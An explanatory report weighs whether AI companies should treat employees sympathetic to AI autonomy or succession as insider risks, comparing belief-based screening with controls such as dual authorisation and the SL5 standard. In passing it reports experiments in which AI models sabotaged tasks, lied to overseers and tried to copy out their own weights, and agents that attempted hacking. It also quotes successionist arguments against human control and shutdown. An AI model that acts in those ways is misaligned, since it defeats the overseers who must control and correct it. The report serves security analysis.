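# Whether AI developers should treat staff sympathetic to AI autonomy as an insider risk

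## Insider risk and the range of sympathy for AI autonomy

Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access harms an organisation through that access, knowingly or not. The term comes from government security, where the best-known cases are spies and leakers. Companies that build advanced AI also have reason to worry about it, because their staff can access the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Staff also design the tests a model must pass before release and maintain the software that monitors it.

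Some people who work for AI developers think that AI systems deserve rights or freedom, or that AI may rightly succeed humanity. The fear is that one of them will help a misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. A developer that takes this fear seriously could consider such views when deciding whom to trust. It could instead ignore them and control what all staff can access and do, whatever their opinions. Or it could conclude that the suspicion is the main danger, because it silences or drives away people whose warnings the company needs. Few authors have written on this exact question, so this report partly reconstructs the arguments on every side from related work on espionage, AI security and employment law.

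### Access, opportunity and motive

The official American definitions of insider risk do not require malice. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) collects several of them. The National Insider Threat Task Force's 2012 definition covers an insider who uses authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's definition includes carelessness and mistakes. These definitions cover an employee who does harm believing it is right, just as they cover one who sells secrets for money.

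Pistillo and colleagues reduce the definitions to two elements: the insider has authorised access and takes an action that can do damage. Besides passwords, access can include a "special understanding" of the organisation, such as knowing which alerts nobody reads.

Neither element includes motive, and the cases in the memorandum suggest why. Robert Hanssen, an FBI official, passed counterintelligence to a foreign state. Chelsea Manning, an army analyst, sent classified reports and diplomatic cables to online outlets. Terry Childs, San Francisco's principal network engineer, locked the city out of part of its own network. Their reasons had little in common, but each had legitimate access and a chance to misuse it.

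The same separation between belief, access and opportunity applies at an AI developer. An engineer who feels strongly about AI freedom cannot copy the weights without a way to reach them, while a thief could steal them through an engineer who has no opinion about AI but has full access and a reused password. Opportunity depends on whether the person works alone, whether anyone reads the logs, and whether the act can be finished before somebody notices. A company can limit access and opportunity without learning what its staff believe. This does not fully answer those who would count beliefs as a risk, because a determined person looks for opportunities that a careless one only comes across by chance.

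People fear that an insider sympathetic to AI autonomy could copy a model's weights out of the company, beyond the reach of its internal safeguards, or weaken oversight, for instance by exempting one model's activity from monitoring. An evaluator could hide a test result in which a model deceived its users. An operator could obstruct a shutdown, which may require only inaction. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's guide counts "noncompliance with maintenance or IT procedures" as a form of sabotage. A tired employee with no sympathy for AI could cause most of these harms by accident.

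The memorandum's lead authors work at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and they argue that the model should count as an insider too. Models now have access to classified government networks, and in experiments they have sabotaged tasks, lied to overseers and tried to copy out their own weights. The authors call the resulting risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. The experiments don't fully support that claim because, as the authors concede, models may not behave in deployment as they do in adversarial tests. Part of that caveat is already out of date, since Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite real incidents in which AI agents tried to hack government websites and outside companies.

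The event that worries people about sympathetic staff involves two insiders, a person and a model. A control that stops either one ends their collaboration, but it does not stop what the other could do alone.

### The tools in dispute

AI developers might borrow tools that governments have long used to manage insider risk. The United States judges people who will see classified information against a common set of guidelines, keeps vetting them while they hold the job, and monitors user activity on every classified network. The AI company examples that follow are hypothetical.

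Personnel vetting means checking a person, before and during employment, to decide how far to trust them with access. A developer might speak to an engineer's former employers before adding the engineer to the small group that can read the weights. Access control limits what a person can reach or do. A developer might require dual authorisation, the approval of two people, before anyone copies the weights out of the main storage system. Monitoring means recording and checking what people do with their access. A developer might log every download from that storage system and alert the security team when somebody moves an unusual amount of data.

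None of these examples involves an opinion about AI, but each could. The vetting interviewer could ask whether AI systems should be free. A manager could keep someone known to believe in AI succession out of the weights group, or ask security to read one engineer's logs more closely because of a blog post. These measures are belief-based screening, which means vetting, access limits or monitoring that depend on what a person thinks about AI. Conduct-based controls, by contrast, apply to everyone in a role and respond to actions.

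Official practice does not settle which of the two is right. The American guidance refers to engaging insiders who are "on the path to a hostile, negligent, or damaging act". Much of the dispute depends on whether an opinion is a first step on such a path.

### What "sympathetic" can mean

Sympathetic staff are employees who favour more freedom, rights or power for AI systems. The phrase covers people who would disagree sharply with one another. Writers on the subject seldom distinguish between these views, and the ordering of them here, from weakest to strongest, is a reconstruction.

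The mildest view is that models might have welfare, meaning interests that matter morally. A person can hold this view while thinking it only somewhat possible that a model suffers, and can want research on the question while also wanting humans to stay firmly in charge. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a research programme on model welfare.

A stronger view is that it would be good for AI systems to have some legal or moral rights, such as the right to own property or not to be deleted. This view is in tension with ordinary practice at AI developers, which routinely retire old models. But it is still a proposal about what the law or company policy should be, and people often campaign to change laws while obeying them.

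The next view is that AI should be free of human control. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the Turing Award in 2025, spoke about it to David A. Price for an October 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts at length. Sutton compared AI to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off for doing the wrong thing. He complained that most discussion of AI assumes that people want to be able to control it. Somebody who agrees with him rejects the premise of much safety work, including the off-switch.

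Successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the dominant form of intelligence, goes further still. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* describes ideologies that present replacement as desirable, heroic, inevitable or some mixture of these. But a person who thinks replacement is inevitable may dread it, so a screening question that failed to separate prediction from approval would flag some of the people most frightened of AI.

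Approval can also be conditional. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander describes two imagined futures. In one, AIs with recognisable hopes, art and politics spread across the galaxy and remember humans fondly. In the other, a machine with no inner life kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He could accept something like the first, but he would want to know that the AIs were conscious, were distinct individuals, and cared about things like art, philosophy and science for their own sake.

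Alexander thinks people would be right to fight an alien fleet coming to kill humanity and take the Earth, however advanced or conscious the aliens were. He is most willing to accept successors that do not want to replace humanity by force, and he doubts that acceptable ones will appear by default. Someone who holds this version of successionism has good reason to stop a misaligned model from escaping, because it would probably be the wrong successor. Others set fewer conditions. Alexander quotes a website where effective accelerationists, who want technological progress to go as fast as possible, declare "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure".

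The strongest of the five views is that one should break rules to help AI. It is the only one that is an intention to act. The others are beliefs about what models are or what would be good, and a person can hold any of them without ever changing a permission setting.

The scale measures how large a change in the world someone would welcome, not how close they are to acting. An engineer who believes only that a model can suffer, and rejects every other view on the list, might keep a copy of it out of pity. A convinced successionist might regard secret rule-breaking as wrong, or as useless for a process that will take centuries. Both people are hypothetical, but their positions are coherent, and a screen that ranked staff by the boldness of their opinions would wrongly rate the successionist as the greater risk.

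### Dissent and unauthorised action

Open argument against a developer's assumptions is dissent. For example, *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the usual case for delay rests on an unstated preference for the human species rather than an impartial concern for well-being or suffering. The post accepts that a consistent case for delay is possible, for example if the AIs would not be conscious in a morally relevant way. An employee could circulate that post at work, speak against a planned shutdown, ask for an internal review or resign in protest, and the decision would still rest with the people who had the authority to make it.

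An unauthorised action takes a decision away from the people entitled to make it. An employee who loses the argument about a shutdown and then quietly leaves the model running has done this, whether out of concern for the model or for customers. The case is harder when an employee hides evidence. Suppose an evaluator persuades a safety committee to relax monitoring after leaving the worst test results out of the report. The committee formally approved the change, but it relied on the evaluator's false account, so it makes more sense to treat this as an insider's act than as a decision by the company.

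Public statements of belief count as dissent. An employer may still dislike them, as xAI showed when it dismissed Michael Druggan after he posted about AI succession.

### How common successionism is

Larry Page, a founder of Google, is the most famous successionist, though the accounts of his views cited here are all secondhand. He quarrelled with Elon Musk about AI at Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015, and called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. According to the New York Times account, reproduced in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, an online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Page predicted that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and that the best would win. Musk replied that the machines would then destroy humanity. Price's essay cites *Life 3.0*, a book by the physicist Max Tegmark, for Page's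 claim that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The essay dates the conversation to 2017, the year the book came out, but Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* also gives 2015.

*My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism* quotes Sutton as saying that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". He is more conditional in Price's essay, where he says that he sees nothing sacred in human DNA and that humans' disappearance would be OK if they really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. Nothing in this remark about a hypothetical future suggests that he would help a present-day system evade its operators.

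Price asked Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who works at Microsoft but does not speak for it, how many people hold such views. Lanier said that the views often came up among AI researchers at dinners and parties. He described a feeling that people who favour humans over AI carry a "mind virus" and should not be trusted on the subject. He also said that few people hold the belief, though they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". The belief could be both rare and widely discussed if a few people talk about it a great deal, or if many repeat it without believing it. Lanier is well placed to observe this, but his account is one person's impression.

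Other observers disagree about the size of the group, and none of them has measured it. Price calls the position niche. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, written by a critic, calls this kind of pro-extinction ideology "fairly widespread within Silicon Valley". *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox article of May 2026, describes a subculture "growing in importance" and reports on an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 about building a "Worthy Successor" to humanity. The symposium's organiser, Dan Faggella, joked to a speaker who wanted AI to remain a tool that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. If that is accurate, it suggests the view is uncommon.

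No known survey supports the claim, made in online arguments, that 5 to 10% of AI researchers would accept the replacement of humanity. The closest thing to a source is one AI safety researcher's impression, published in 2024 and based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. The online arguments cite no source for the 5 to 10% figure, and it is unclear whether it came from the same researcher.

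This estimate is one person's honest impression after asking around, which has some value but is weak evidence. Its upper end is ten times its lower end. Colleagues who choose to discuss extinction with a safety researcher are not a random sample, and they did not all answer the same question. The category is also very broad, because it includes people who would sacrifice humanity out of selfishness, short-sightedness or anger at humanity's record, and these people may have no sympathy for AI. Finally, AI developers in general are a different population from the few employees at a leading company who can access the weights.

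A real survey with a similar-looking figure may add to the confusion. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses a poll in which AI Impacts, a research group, asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Half of the respondents answered 5% or more. That figure is an estimate of how likely the disaster is and does not measure how many researchers would welcome it. Respondents who gave high answers may well have been the most alarmed.

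### When the company itself hands over control

An insider has permission to be in the system but does something there that the permission does not cover, so Page is an awkward example for a debate about staff. A person who runs an AI company and believes in succession can direct its work towards the future he prefers without smuggling anything out. If he has the authority to do so, he breaks no insider rule.

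However, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a post of 1 May that the company wants to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them" (quoted in Torres, 2026, *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*). A successionist at OpenAI therefore disagrees with the company's declared purpose. AI companies are nonetheless giving their own AI agents more and more to do, for commercial reasons unrelated to anyone's sympathy for AI autonomy.

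The *Handoff* report by Pistillo and colleagues divides this transfer into doing the work, reviewing the work and making the decisions. Doing the work is far along: by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for review, and people read about 50 of them. The report estimates that people there see about 0.0001% or less of all agent activity. Decision-making has shifted least. People still set the broad research direction, and senior staff or safety committees still approve consequential steps such as releasing a model. But by Anthropic's own measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Much of this evidence depends on what the companies choose to disclose, and each company uses its own measures.

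The report lists approving weaker oversight of other agents among the decisions that could pass to AI agents. An engineer who switches off a monitor without approval is an insider threat of the kind that vetting, access control and monitoring are meant to prevent. If the chief scientist approves the same change through the proper process, it may be just as dangerous, but checks on the engineer's beliefs would not have prevented it. Pistillo and colleagues so ask policymakers for a minimum standard of transparency about how much decision-making companies have handed to AI agents, and do not ask for personnel checks.

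Delegation also makes it harder to decide when unwitting harm counts as careless insider conduct. One developer has admitted that its teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. Approving such a change is careless if company rules require the engineer to read and understand it first, but if the company has dropped that requirement to save time, the engineer is doing the job as the company now defines it.

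## The case for counting these sympathies in vetting and access

No author appears to have made the whole case for treating sympathy with AI autonomy as a security concern. Anyone making it has to draw on security research, successionists' stated aims, and the way governments choose people to trust with secrets and weapons.

### How weak evidence could matter

Most employees of a leading AI company could not release a dangerous model. A few could, such as an engineer who can read the weights or an administrator who decides what an AI agent may connect to, and it might take them only an afternoon.

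Someone who takes an AI model from the company for money knows that it is theft, and shame and fear of prison deter many would-be thieves. A person who believes the AI has a right to be free would feel no shame, because to them the act would be closer to helping a prisoner escape. The threat of punishment also works less well on people who think they are doing their duty.

This argument depends on a belief that successionists hold, which is that it is wrong to keep the machines down or even to align them with human values, according to the Vox article on the "Worthy Successor" symposium. Most AI companies say they are trying to achieve such alignment. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist proposed that AI should work out how to merge with humans and that people should then "take it off the leash". A researcher from a major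 AI company said that, on the cosmic level, he was okay with humans not surviving at all. The article doesn't suggest that he would act on this at work, but it shows that AI companies employ people who hold such views.

The harm might also be permanent. A company can change a leaked password or compensate customers after an outage, but it cannot recall copied weights, and a misaligned AI running on somebody else's machines might work to avoid discovery. Employers can usually trust people and correct their mistakes later, but that might not be possible here.

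A person who expects an enormous loss may be willing to act on weak evidence that sympathisers pose a greater risk. Let *p* be the chance that an ordinary member of the group with access to the weights deliberately helps a dangerous model get out in a given year, *r* how many times more likely a sympathiser is to do it, and *L* the resulting loss. Replacing the sympathiser with an equally able colleague then saves, on average, (*r* − 1) × *p* × *L* a year. To use invented numbers, if *p* is one in 100,000, *r* is 3 and *L* is $1 trillion, the saving is $20 million a year, which would justify passing over all but the most sought-after engineers. If sympathy raises the risk by only a tenth, so that *r* is 1.1, the saving is still $1 million a year.

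However, excluding sympathisers reduces the expected loss only if *r* is above 1, and the size of the possible loss doesn't show whether it is. Suppose *r* is 0.9, because sympathisers care more than their colleagues about which AI gets loose. Excluding one would then add $1 million a year to the expected loss. The evidence on ideology and spying, which a later section examines, bears on whether *r* is high, but nobody has measured *r* for AI staff.

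The same formula would justify screening for anything that slightly raises the risk, such as debt or a bad temper. A defender can reply that governments already look into people's debts, and that a belief in AI freedom is directly relevant to this harm. That reply is fair, but the value of *r* is still a guess.

An employee who thinks AI should be free would copy the weights only if they also believed that the model now on the company's servers deserves freedom and that secretly breaking the rules is an acceptable way to free it. Pity for one model may bring someone closer to holding both beliefs than the view that AI should succeed humanity does.

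### Fitness for the post

A second argument is that some jobs exist to keep AI under human control, and people who reject that aim are a poor choice for them, even if they are honest and would never betray the company.

Such a rejection might look like Richard Sutton's comparison of AI to a child whose parent would not want an off button. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, points out that Sutton does not run a big technology company or design its models. But suppose somebody who shares his view applies to test a developer's shutdown procedure. Much of that work depends on discretion. The tester decides how long to keep looking for a way around the shutdown and whether an odd result is serious enough to alert a manager, so a half-hearted tester could do the job badly for years without breaking a rule.

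Employers in other fields reason this way. A vaccination programme would hesitate to appoint a director who opposes vaccines, even if nobody suspected the candidate of planning sabotage.

The argument applies to only a small number of jobs. It gives no reason to turn away an engineer who makes training runs cheaper, whatever that engineer thinks about AI rights. It also doesn't count against people who believe that models may suffer but want humans to stay in charge. It does count against some people with no sympathy for AI, because an evaluator who thinks AI is harmless and safety tests are just for show might be as careless as one who wants the model to go free.

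A company persuaded by this argument should therefore ask applicants about the duty itself, because reluctance to perform it is better evidence of unfitness than a belief about what AI deserves. It could ask whether they would shut a model down on instruction even if they thought the model had interests of its own. People with very different views about AI could honestly say yes. Judges apply laws they would have voted against, and an engineer who thinks human control is philosophically mistaken can still carry it out properly.

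### Four policies the arguments might support

An employer who accepts some of this reasoning still has to decide what to do about it.

Refusing to hire sympathisers is the hardest policy to defend. It assumes that they are dangerous anywhere in the company, but the motive argument began from the fact that only a few posts carry dangerous access. A defender would have to add that access spreads as people change teams and borrow one another's permissions. That does happen, but it exposes the company to all its staff, not only sympathisers, and the company would do better to fix the permissions.

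Barring sympathisers from certain roles requires less. The company can rely on the motive argument if it believes sympathy raises the risk of betrayal in that role, or on the fitness argument if the role exists to control AI. It also has to know which roles are sensitive and be able to fill them with similarly skilled people. An employee it wrongly excludes loses an assignment but keeps their job, though colleagues in a small team will probably guess the reason.

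Reviewers have limited time, so a company that monitors sympathisers more closely must believe that an hour spent on their logs will find more than an hour spent on the logs of colleagues with the same access. If reviewers have time to check everyone who can reach the weights, knowing employees' opinions adds little. When the suspicion is wrong, monitoring an employee does less damage than excluding them, at least until they find out about it.

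A disclosure policy would require staff to declare their views on AI, as they might declare shares in a competitor. A declaration prevents nothing by itself, so the policy is useful only if people answer truthfully and the company has a good reason to reject, reassign or watch those who declare sympathy.

### The dismissal of Michael Druggan

In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed Michael Druggan, an employee who had publicly defended AI succession. TechIssuesToday, a small technology site, gives the fullest account. Druggan took part in what he called the "worthy successor" movement. In a long post on X he imagined a future AI with "10^100 times the moral significance of a human". He wrote that it would be extremely selfish of him to do anything to prevent it from existing, even if it threatened him or the people he cared about most. When another user said that they would prefer their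 child to live, Druggan answered, "Selfish tbh." That reply is no longer on X, but somebody kept a screenshot.

Druggan announced on X that he had lost his job over his posts there about his "stance on AI philosophy". Musk responded to the news with "Philosophical disagreements", according to PUPUWEB's *Could AI's Wild Ethics Debate at xAI Impact Your Job Security?*. That quotation is best treated as unconfirmed, because TechIssuesToday does not include it and PUPUWEB is a weak source. PUPUWEB also repeats an unsourced claim that 10% of AI researchers might accept human extinction, which TechIssuesToday traces only to people arguing on Reddit.

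Druggan later said that he was not "anti-human" and did not want extinction. He said he had meant that things other than humans can matter morally, and that this depends on intelligence and emotion, not DNA. He still maintained that creating superintelligence was "worth the risk", even if it threatened humanity.

By his account, xAI dismissed him over his opinions. Neither site reports a security breach or misuse of access. Neither describes what he could access at xAI, so it is unclear whether he held one of the few posts the motive argument is about.

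Druggan's posts partly fit that argument. A person who would accept danger to his own family for the sake of a superior mind has, if he means it, given up a restraint that most people have. But Druggan was writing about whether such a mind should come into existence, and xAI is itself trying to build ever more capable AI. He did not say that he would help a present-day model evade its operators. The fitness argument would be stronger if his job had been to keep models under control, but neither account suggests that it was.

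Embarrassment may explain the dismissal better than either argument. An xAI employee had told a stranger that it was selfish to want a child to live, and TechIssuesToday notes that the company had recently apologised for violent and antisemitic posts by its chatbot, Grok. The case shows that an AI company may act on an employee's beliefs, but not that xAI considered them a security risk.

Benjamin De Kraker had quit his engineering job at xAI earlier in 2025. The company objected to a post in which he ranked its unreleased Grok 3 model against competitors, and it threatened to dismiss him unless he took the post down. According to PUPUWEB, he called the rule absurd because the product was already public knowledge. A company can apply a rule against discussing unreleased products without judging anyone's philosophy, because the rule concerns what employees disclose. It is harder to say what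 rule Druggan broke, if any. In August 2023, Musk had promised to pay the legal bills of people whose employers treated them unfairly for posting on his platform.

### Proposals for vetting AI staff

Security researchers have proposed stricter vetting at AI companies without proposing to ask staff what they think about AI. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on interviews and a workshop with leaders in industry, government and civil society, calls for "personnel vetting adapted for access to sensitive AI capabilities", alongside measures such as sharing classified threat intelligence with AI companies. The stated reason for these measures is that a few private companies face threats from nation states that none of them could handle alone, so the concern is foreign agents and the people they recruit.

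The experts did not put vetting among their top ten priorities, which include tamper-resistant hardware to hold the weights, protection for weights and data while in use, and rules on what AI agents may do.

The word "adapted" could allow for a question about AI, though the summary by Gekker and colleagues does not suggest that they intend one. A patriotic successionist with no debts and no foreign contacts would probably pass an ordinary government check. Someone worried about sympathetic staff would therefore want to add to the existing system, not just copy it.

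A post on an online AI safety forum comes closer to proposing that organisations screen people's minds. It surveys research on insider threats and recommends that organisations try monitoring tools that use human-resources or psychological data. It argues that computer logs record what people do but reveal little about why, whereas past projects, business travel, missed promotions and poor reviews may help explain their motives. A system with this information could adjust its checks to each person, for example by temporarily withdrawing access to sensitive documents from someone whose trustworthiness score had fallen because of suspicious login times.

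The post also cites a 2022 RAND Corporation literature review that reports a correlation between deliberate insider harm and "dark" personality traits such as narcissism, deceitfulness and emotional coldness. But the author considers screening applicants for these traits impractical, since people can hide them, particularly while they are being hired. The author prefers that colleagues check on one another's wellbeing, including money troubles and mental health, and that most reports lead to help. The author accepts that staff may find psychological questionnaires overbearing and automated searches of their social media a violation of privacy. The data are also poor, because companies that fear for their reputations rarely report insider incidents.

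Opinions about AI come up only in the discussion below the post, where a reader argues that insider threats matter a great deal when some employees at a laboratory do not believe AI is a serious danger. The author agrees, writing that some staff at large laboratories will always disagree with their employer's policy, especially on whether to publish models openly. The author says this raises the base rate of insider threats, meaning how common they are before anyone applies a test.

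This exchange links opinions about AI to insider risk more directly than the formal proposals do, but it is a remark in a comment thread with no supporting data. It also covers far more people than sympathisers. An employee who thinks the company is reckless also disagrees with its policy, but may be the person most anxious to keep the model secure.

### What governments assess

The United States government has much more experience deciding whom to trust. Its adjudicators use the thirteen guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which took effect in 2017, to decide who may see classified information. Guideline A concerns allegiance to the United States. Adjudicators have no positive test for allegiance, so they look for signs that it is missing, such as supporting acts against the country or placing another country's interests above those of the United States. The second sign resembles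 the fear that a successionist would place AI's interests above humanity's.

The specific conditions under Guideline A are narrower, and they count sympathy only when it is with unlawful conduct or the people engaged in it. They include taking part in or advocating sabotage, espionage, treason, terrorism or sedition, and sympathy with people who commit such acts. They also include sympathy with groups that use violence or other illegal means for ends such as overthrowing the government or stopping officials from doing their work. An applicant can answer the concern by showing that they were involved only in a group's lawful activities, or took part briefly out of curiosity or academic interest.

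A company that copied this approach would worry about an engineer who praised someone for smuggling a model out of a rival laboratory, but would have no reason to worry about one who attended the symposium in New York or argued that AI systems should one day own property.

Official practice does support one part of the case for counting sympathies. Adjudicators must resolve doubts in favour of national security, so they can refuse a clearance without showing that the applicant would probably betray anyone. A developer that kept people out of the weights group over modest doubts would be applying the same rule. But the rule applies to doubts about matters that the guidelines already treat as relevant, and the two sides dispute whether opinions about AI belong among them.

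Nuclear reliability programmes are a closer parallel to the fitness argument. The American armed forces run one for people who handle, guard or control nuclear weapons, and the Department of Energy runs another for certain staff at its nuclear sites. Both cover physical and mental health, drug and alcohol use, judgement and past conduct. In the department's programme, supervisors, managers, medical staff and security officials each review a person every year, and staff take random drug and alcohol tests. Many of these checks would identify somebody who was ill, exhausted or drinking heavily, whatever their loyalties.

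The military standards have also included a positive attitude towards nuclear weapons duty. This is very close to saying that people who reject a post's purpose are unsuited to it. An officer who thinks it would always be wrong to launch a nuclear weapon is a bad choice for a launch crew, even if the officer would never commit sabotage. Somebody who fails the standard normally loses nuclear duties but can remain in the service. The practice therefore supports barring people from particular roles, but not a general refusal to hire them.

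### People who keep their views to themselves

Any policy based on beliefs requires the company to know what people believe. Druggan posted his opinions and lost his job. The symposium's participants knew that their view was taboo, and Vox could attend only if it named nobody except the keynote speakers. An employee who meant to help a model escape would have good reason to tell an interviewer that AI is only a tool. Screening would then remove honest sympathisers and miss the dishonest ones, who are more dangerous.

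Defenders of screening can reply that an interview need not be the only source of information. Clearance investigators also speak to former colleagues and neighbours, and adjudicators can count a deliberate lie on the application form against the applicant under a separate guideline on personal conduct. An AI company could ask everyone in a control post to confirm that they would carry out a shutdown, and could dismiss anyone found to have lied. The dismissal would then be for the lie, which is conduct. But a lie about one's own willingness is hard to prove. People also change their minds, and an engineer might come to care about a model only after working with it for months.

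A better reply is that the question gives honest people a way to step aside, even if it doesn't catch conspirators. The fitness argument is about people whose conscience would make them do a particular job badly, and many of them have no wish to deceive anyone. If a manager tells them plainly that the post involves shutting models down, some will ask for different work, which the company can easily give them. This works only if employees can safely admit to a scruple. Those who have seen a colleague lose his job over his philosophical views have good reason to keep quiet and take the post.

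## The case for ignoring beliefs and controlling access and conduct

A company can limit what its staff can do even if it cannot find out what they believe. A rule that engineers need a colleague's approval before copying model weights applies equally to someone who wants to sell the weights, someone who wants to free the model and someone who is being blackmailed. Security writers often reason this way about insiders in general, but none appears to have applied the argument at length to staff sympathetic to AI autonomy, so this version is partly a reconstruction.

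### Why the motive may not matter

People betray employers for many reasons. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) mentions personal grievances, misguided ideology, and espionage or sabotage for a foreign power. OpenAI warns its staff about bribes, eavesdroppers in cafés and spies who offer sex or romance, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Mint. In one training scenario, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and asks about work. An employee who chats back has no wish to harm the company, so asking about beliefs would not reveal the danger.

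A company that screened for sympathy with AI would still need other checks for debt, resentment and foreign ties, and each check would produce errors. A limit on copying model weights applies whatever the motive, including motives nobody has thought of. Managers also would not have to judge whether an essay on model welfare is a warning sign or only philosophy.

Under the invented numbers from the case for screening, a good control saves far more than replacing a sympathiser. An ordinary member of the weights group has a one in 100,000 chance each year of helping a dangerous model get out, a sympathiser is three times as likely to do it, and the loss would be $1 trillion. In a group of 50 people that includes one sympathiser, the expected loss is $520 million a year, with $30 million from the sympathiser and $10 million from each colleague. Replacing the sympathiser with an ordinary member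 saves $20 million a year. A control that stops 99 in 100 attempts, whoever makes them, saves about $515 million, and replacing the sympathiser after that saves only another $200,000.

This assumes that the control works as well against a committed sympathiser as against anyone else. If it stopped only 90% of the sympathiser's attempts, replacing that person would still save $2.9 million a year. Anyone who wants to ignore beliefs therefore has to show that the controls are both strong and applied equally to everyone.

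### The five levels of the SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) describes how an AI developer might build such controls. It is a preliminary draft written for a non-profit task force that works with security staff from AI companies and government. It describes a goal, not what any company does now. Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 RAND Corporation report, means protection that could plausibly defeat the top-priority operations of the world's most capable state attackers. The task force wants developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029.

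Under the draft, a company gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on the job's access to critical security systems and to the models that need the strictest protection. Level 1 is for ordinary corporate access, and Level 5 is for custodians, who look after the weights. Vetting, monitoring and obligations increase with the level.

| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Obligations added |
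|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Background disclosure form | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring |
| 3 | The same form | Closer than at levels 1 and 2 | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | The form, plus interviews with the person and with referees | Closer again | Accepting dual authorisation; giving notice of travel |
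| 5 | As at level 4 | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

The company sets the level by job, so two people in the same post face the same checks, whatever either has written about AI. It repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5, or sooner if someone moves to a more sensitive post or monitoring raises a concern.

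Thiergart and colleagues propose dual authorisation for some operations, especially those that involve protected models or their encryption keys. For any operation on the weights, at least one of the two people must be a level 5 custodian. They consider dual authorisation particularly important because private companies have limited ability to vet people against sophisticated adversaries.

The draft contains no question about ideology, and the interviews at levels 4 and 5 concern "character and reliability". An interviewer who finds successionism monstrous might still record it as a defect of character. The disclosure form could also let opinions in. It is modelled on the SF-86, the questionnaire for people seeking an American security clearance, and under the clearance directive, *SEAD 4*, officials consider loyalty to the United States. A company that copied the government's approach would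 have to decide whether it meant loyalty to the country, the employer or humanity. The task force leaves the detailed criteria for judging applicants to a separate framework document.

The draft leaves open whether companies can vet staff well enough without government help, such as shared intelligence or new legal powers. The task force also hasn't settled how to screen foreign citizens and overseas staff to an equivalent standard, or whether privacy laws in California and Illinois permit the monitoring it wants. It recognises misaligned AI as a distinct kind of insider threat, but says that defences against such a model overlap heavily with defences against spies, and leaves more specific measures to later versions.

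### A request to export weights

Suppose a researcher who has publicly argued for AI rights asks to copy a model's weights to another building. She says she needs them for an experiment on how the model represents deception.

Her manager first checks whether her job gives her direct access to the weights. If it doesn't, she cannot make the copy herself. Someone then asks whether the experiment needs a copy. Under the SL5 draft, research that looks inside a model takes place in a weight enclave, an isolated part of the network that holds the weights. She can probably run her experiment there without a copy, so her request might go no further.

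Two people, one of them a custodian, must approve any transfer of the weights. They check its purpose, its destination and who will be responsible for the copy when it arrives. The enclave runs only code that the company has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data keeps the weights inside even if other defences fail, so large authorised transfers between enclaves go on encrypted storage devices. Two authorised people must be present whenever anyone works in the secure area. After a transfer, reviewers can compare what moved with what the two approvers agreed to.

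None of these steps depends on her opinion of AI rights. The result would be the same if she were in debt, if a foreign agency had threatened her family, or if she wanted to run a good experiment. If she tried to make the copy after being refused, the company could suspend her access for the attempt.

A custodian who knew her views might naturally want to look harder at a borderline request from her, and that would sometimes be useful. But if the stated purpose is too vague to justify moving the weights, the custodian should refuse the request no matter who makes it.

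Dual authorisation also fails if both people want to do the same forbidden thing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one custodian in 1,000 would agree to an improper export. If their inclinations are independent, the chance that both members of a pair would agree is one in a million. But people who share a cause may end up working together. If one custodian's willingness raised the other's chance to one in 20, the chance for the pair would be one in 20,000, which is fifty times higher than if they were independent but still twenty times lower than for one person alone. The American government's catalogue of security controls, on which the SL5 draft builds, suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion, which a company can do without asking about anyone's sympathies.

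### What developers could report about motive

Delaney and colleagues wrote their April 2026 guide for developers that must, under new laws in California and New York, report on the risks of using AI models internally. They ask a company to argue that its staff lack the means, motive or opportunity to do serious harm with a model, and preferably to offer evidence on all three.

Almost all the evidence about motive that the guide calls for concerns procedures and conduct. A company would summarise its background checks for high-risk jobs and report cases in which staff broke security rules, whether or not anyone established malice. It would also explain how it identifies and deals with people who show "concerning behavior", and give the number flagged in the reporting period, as far as employment and privacy law allows. The guide lists ideology among the reasons for betrayal but never calls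 for companies to measure it.

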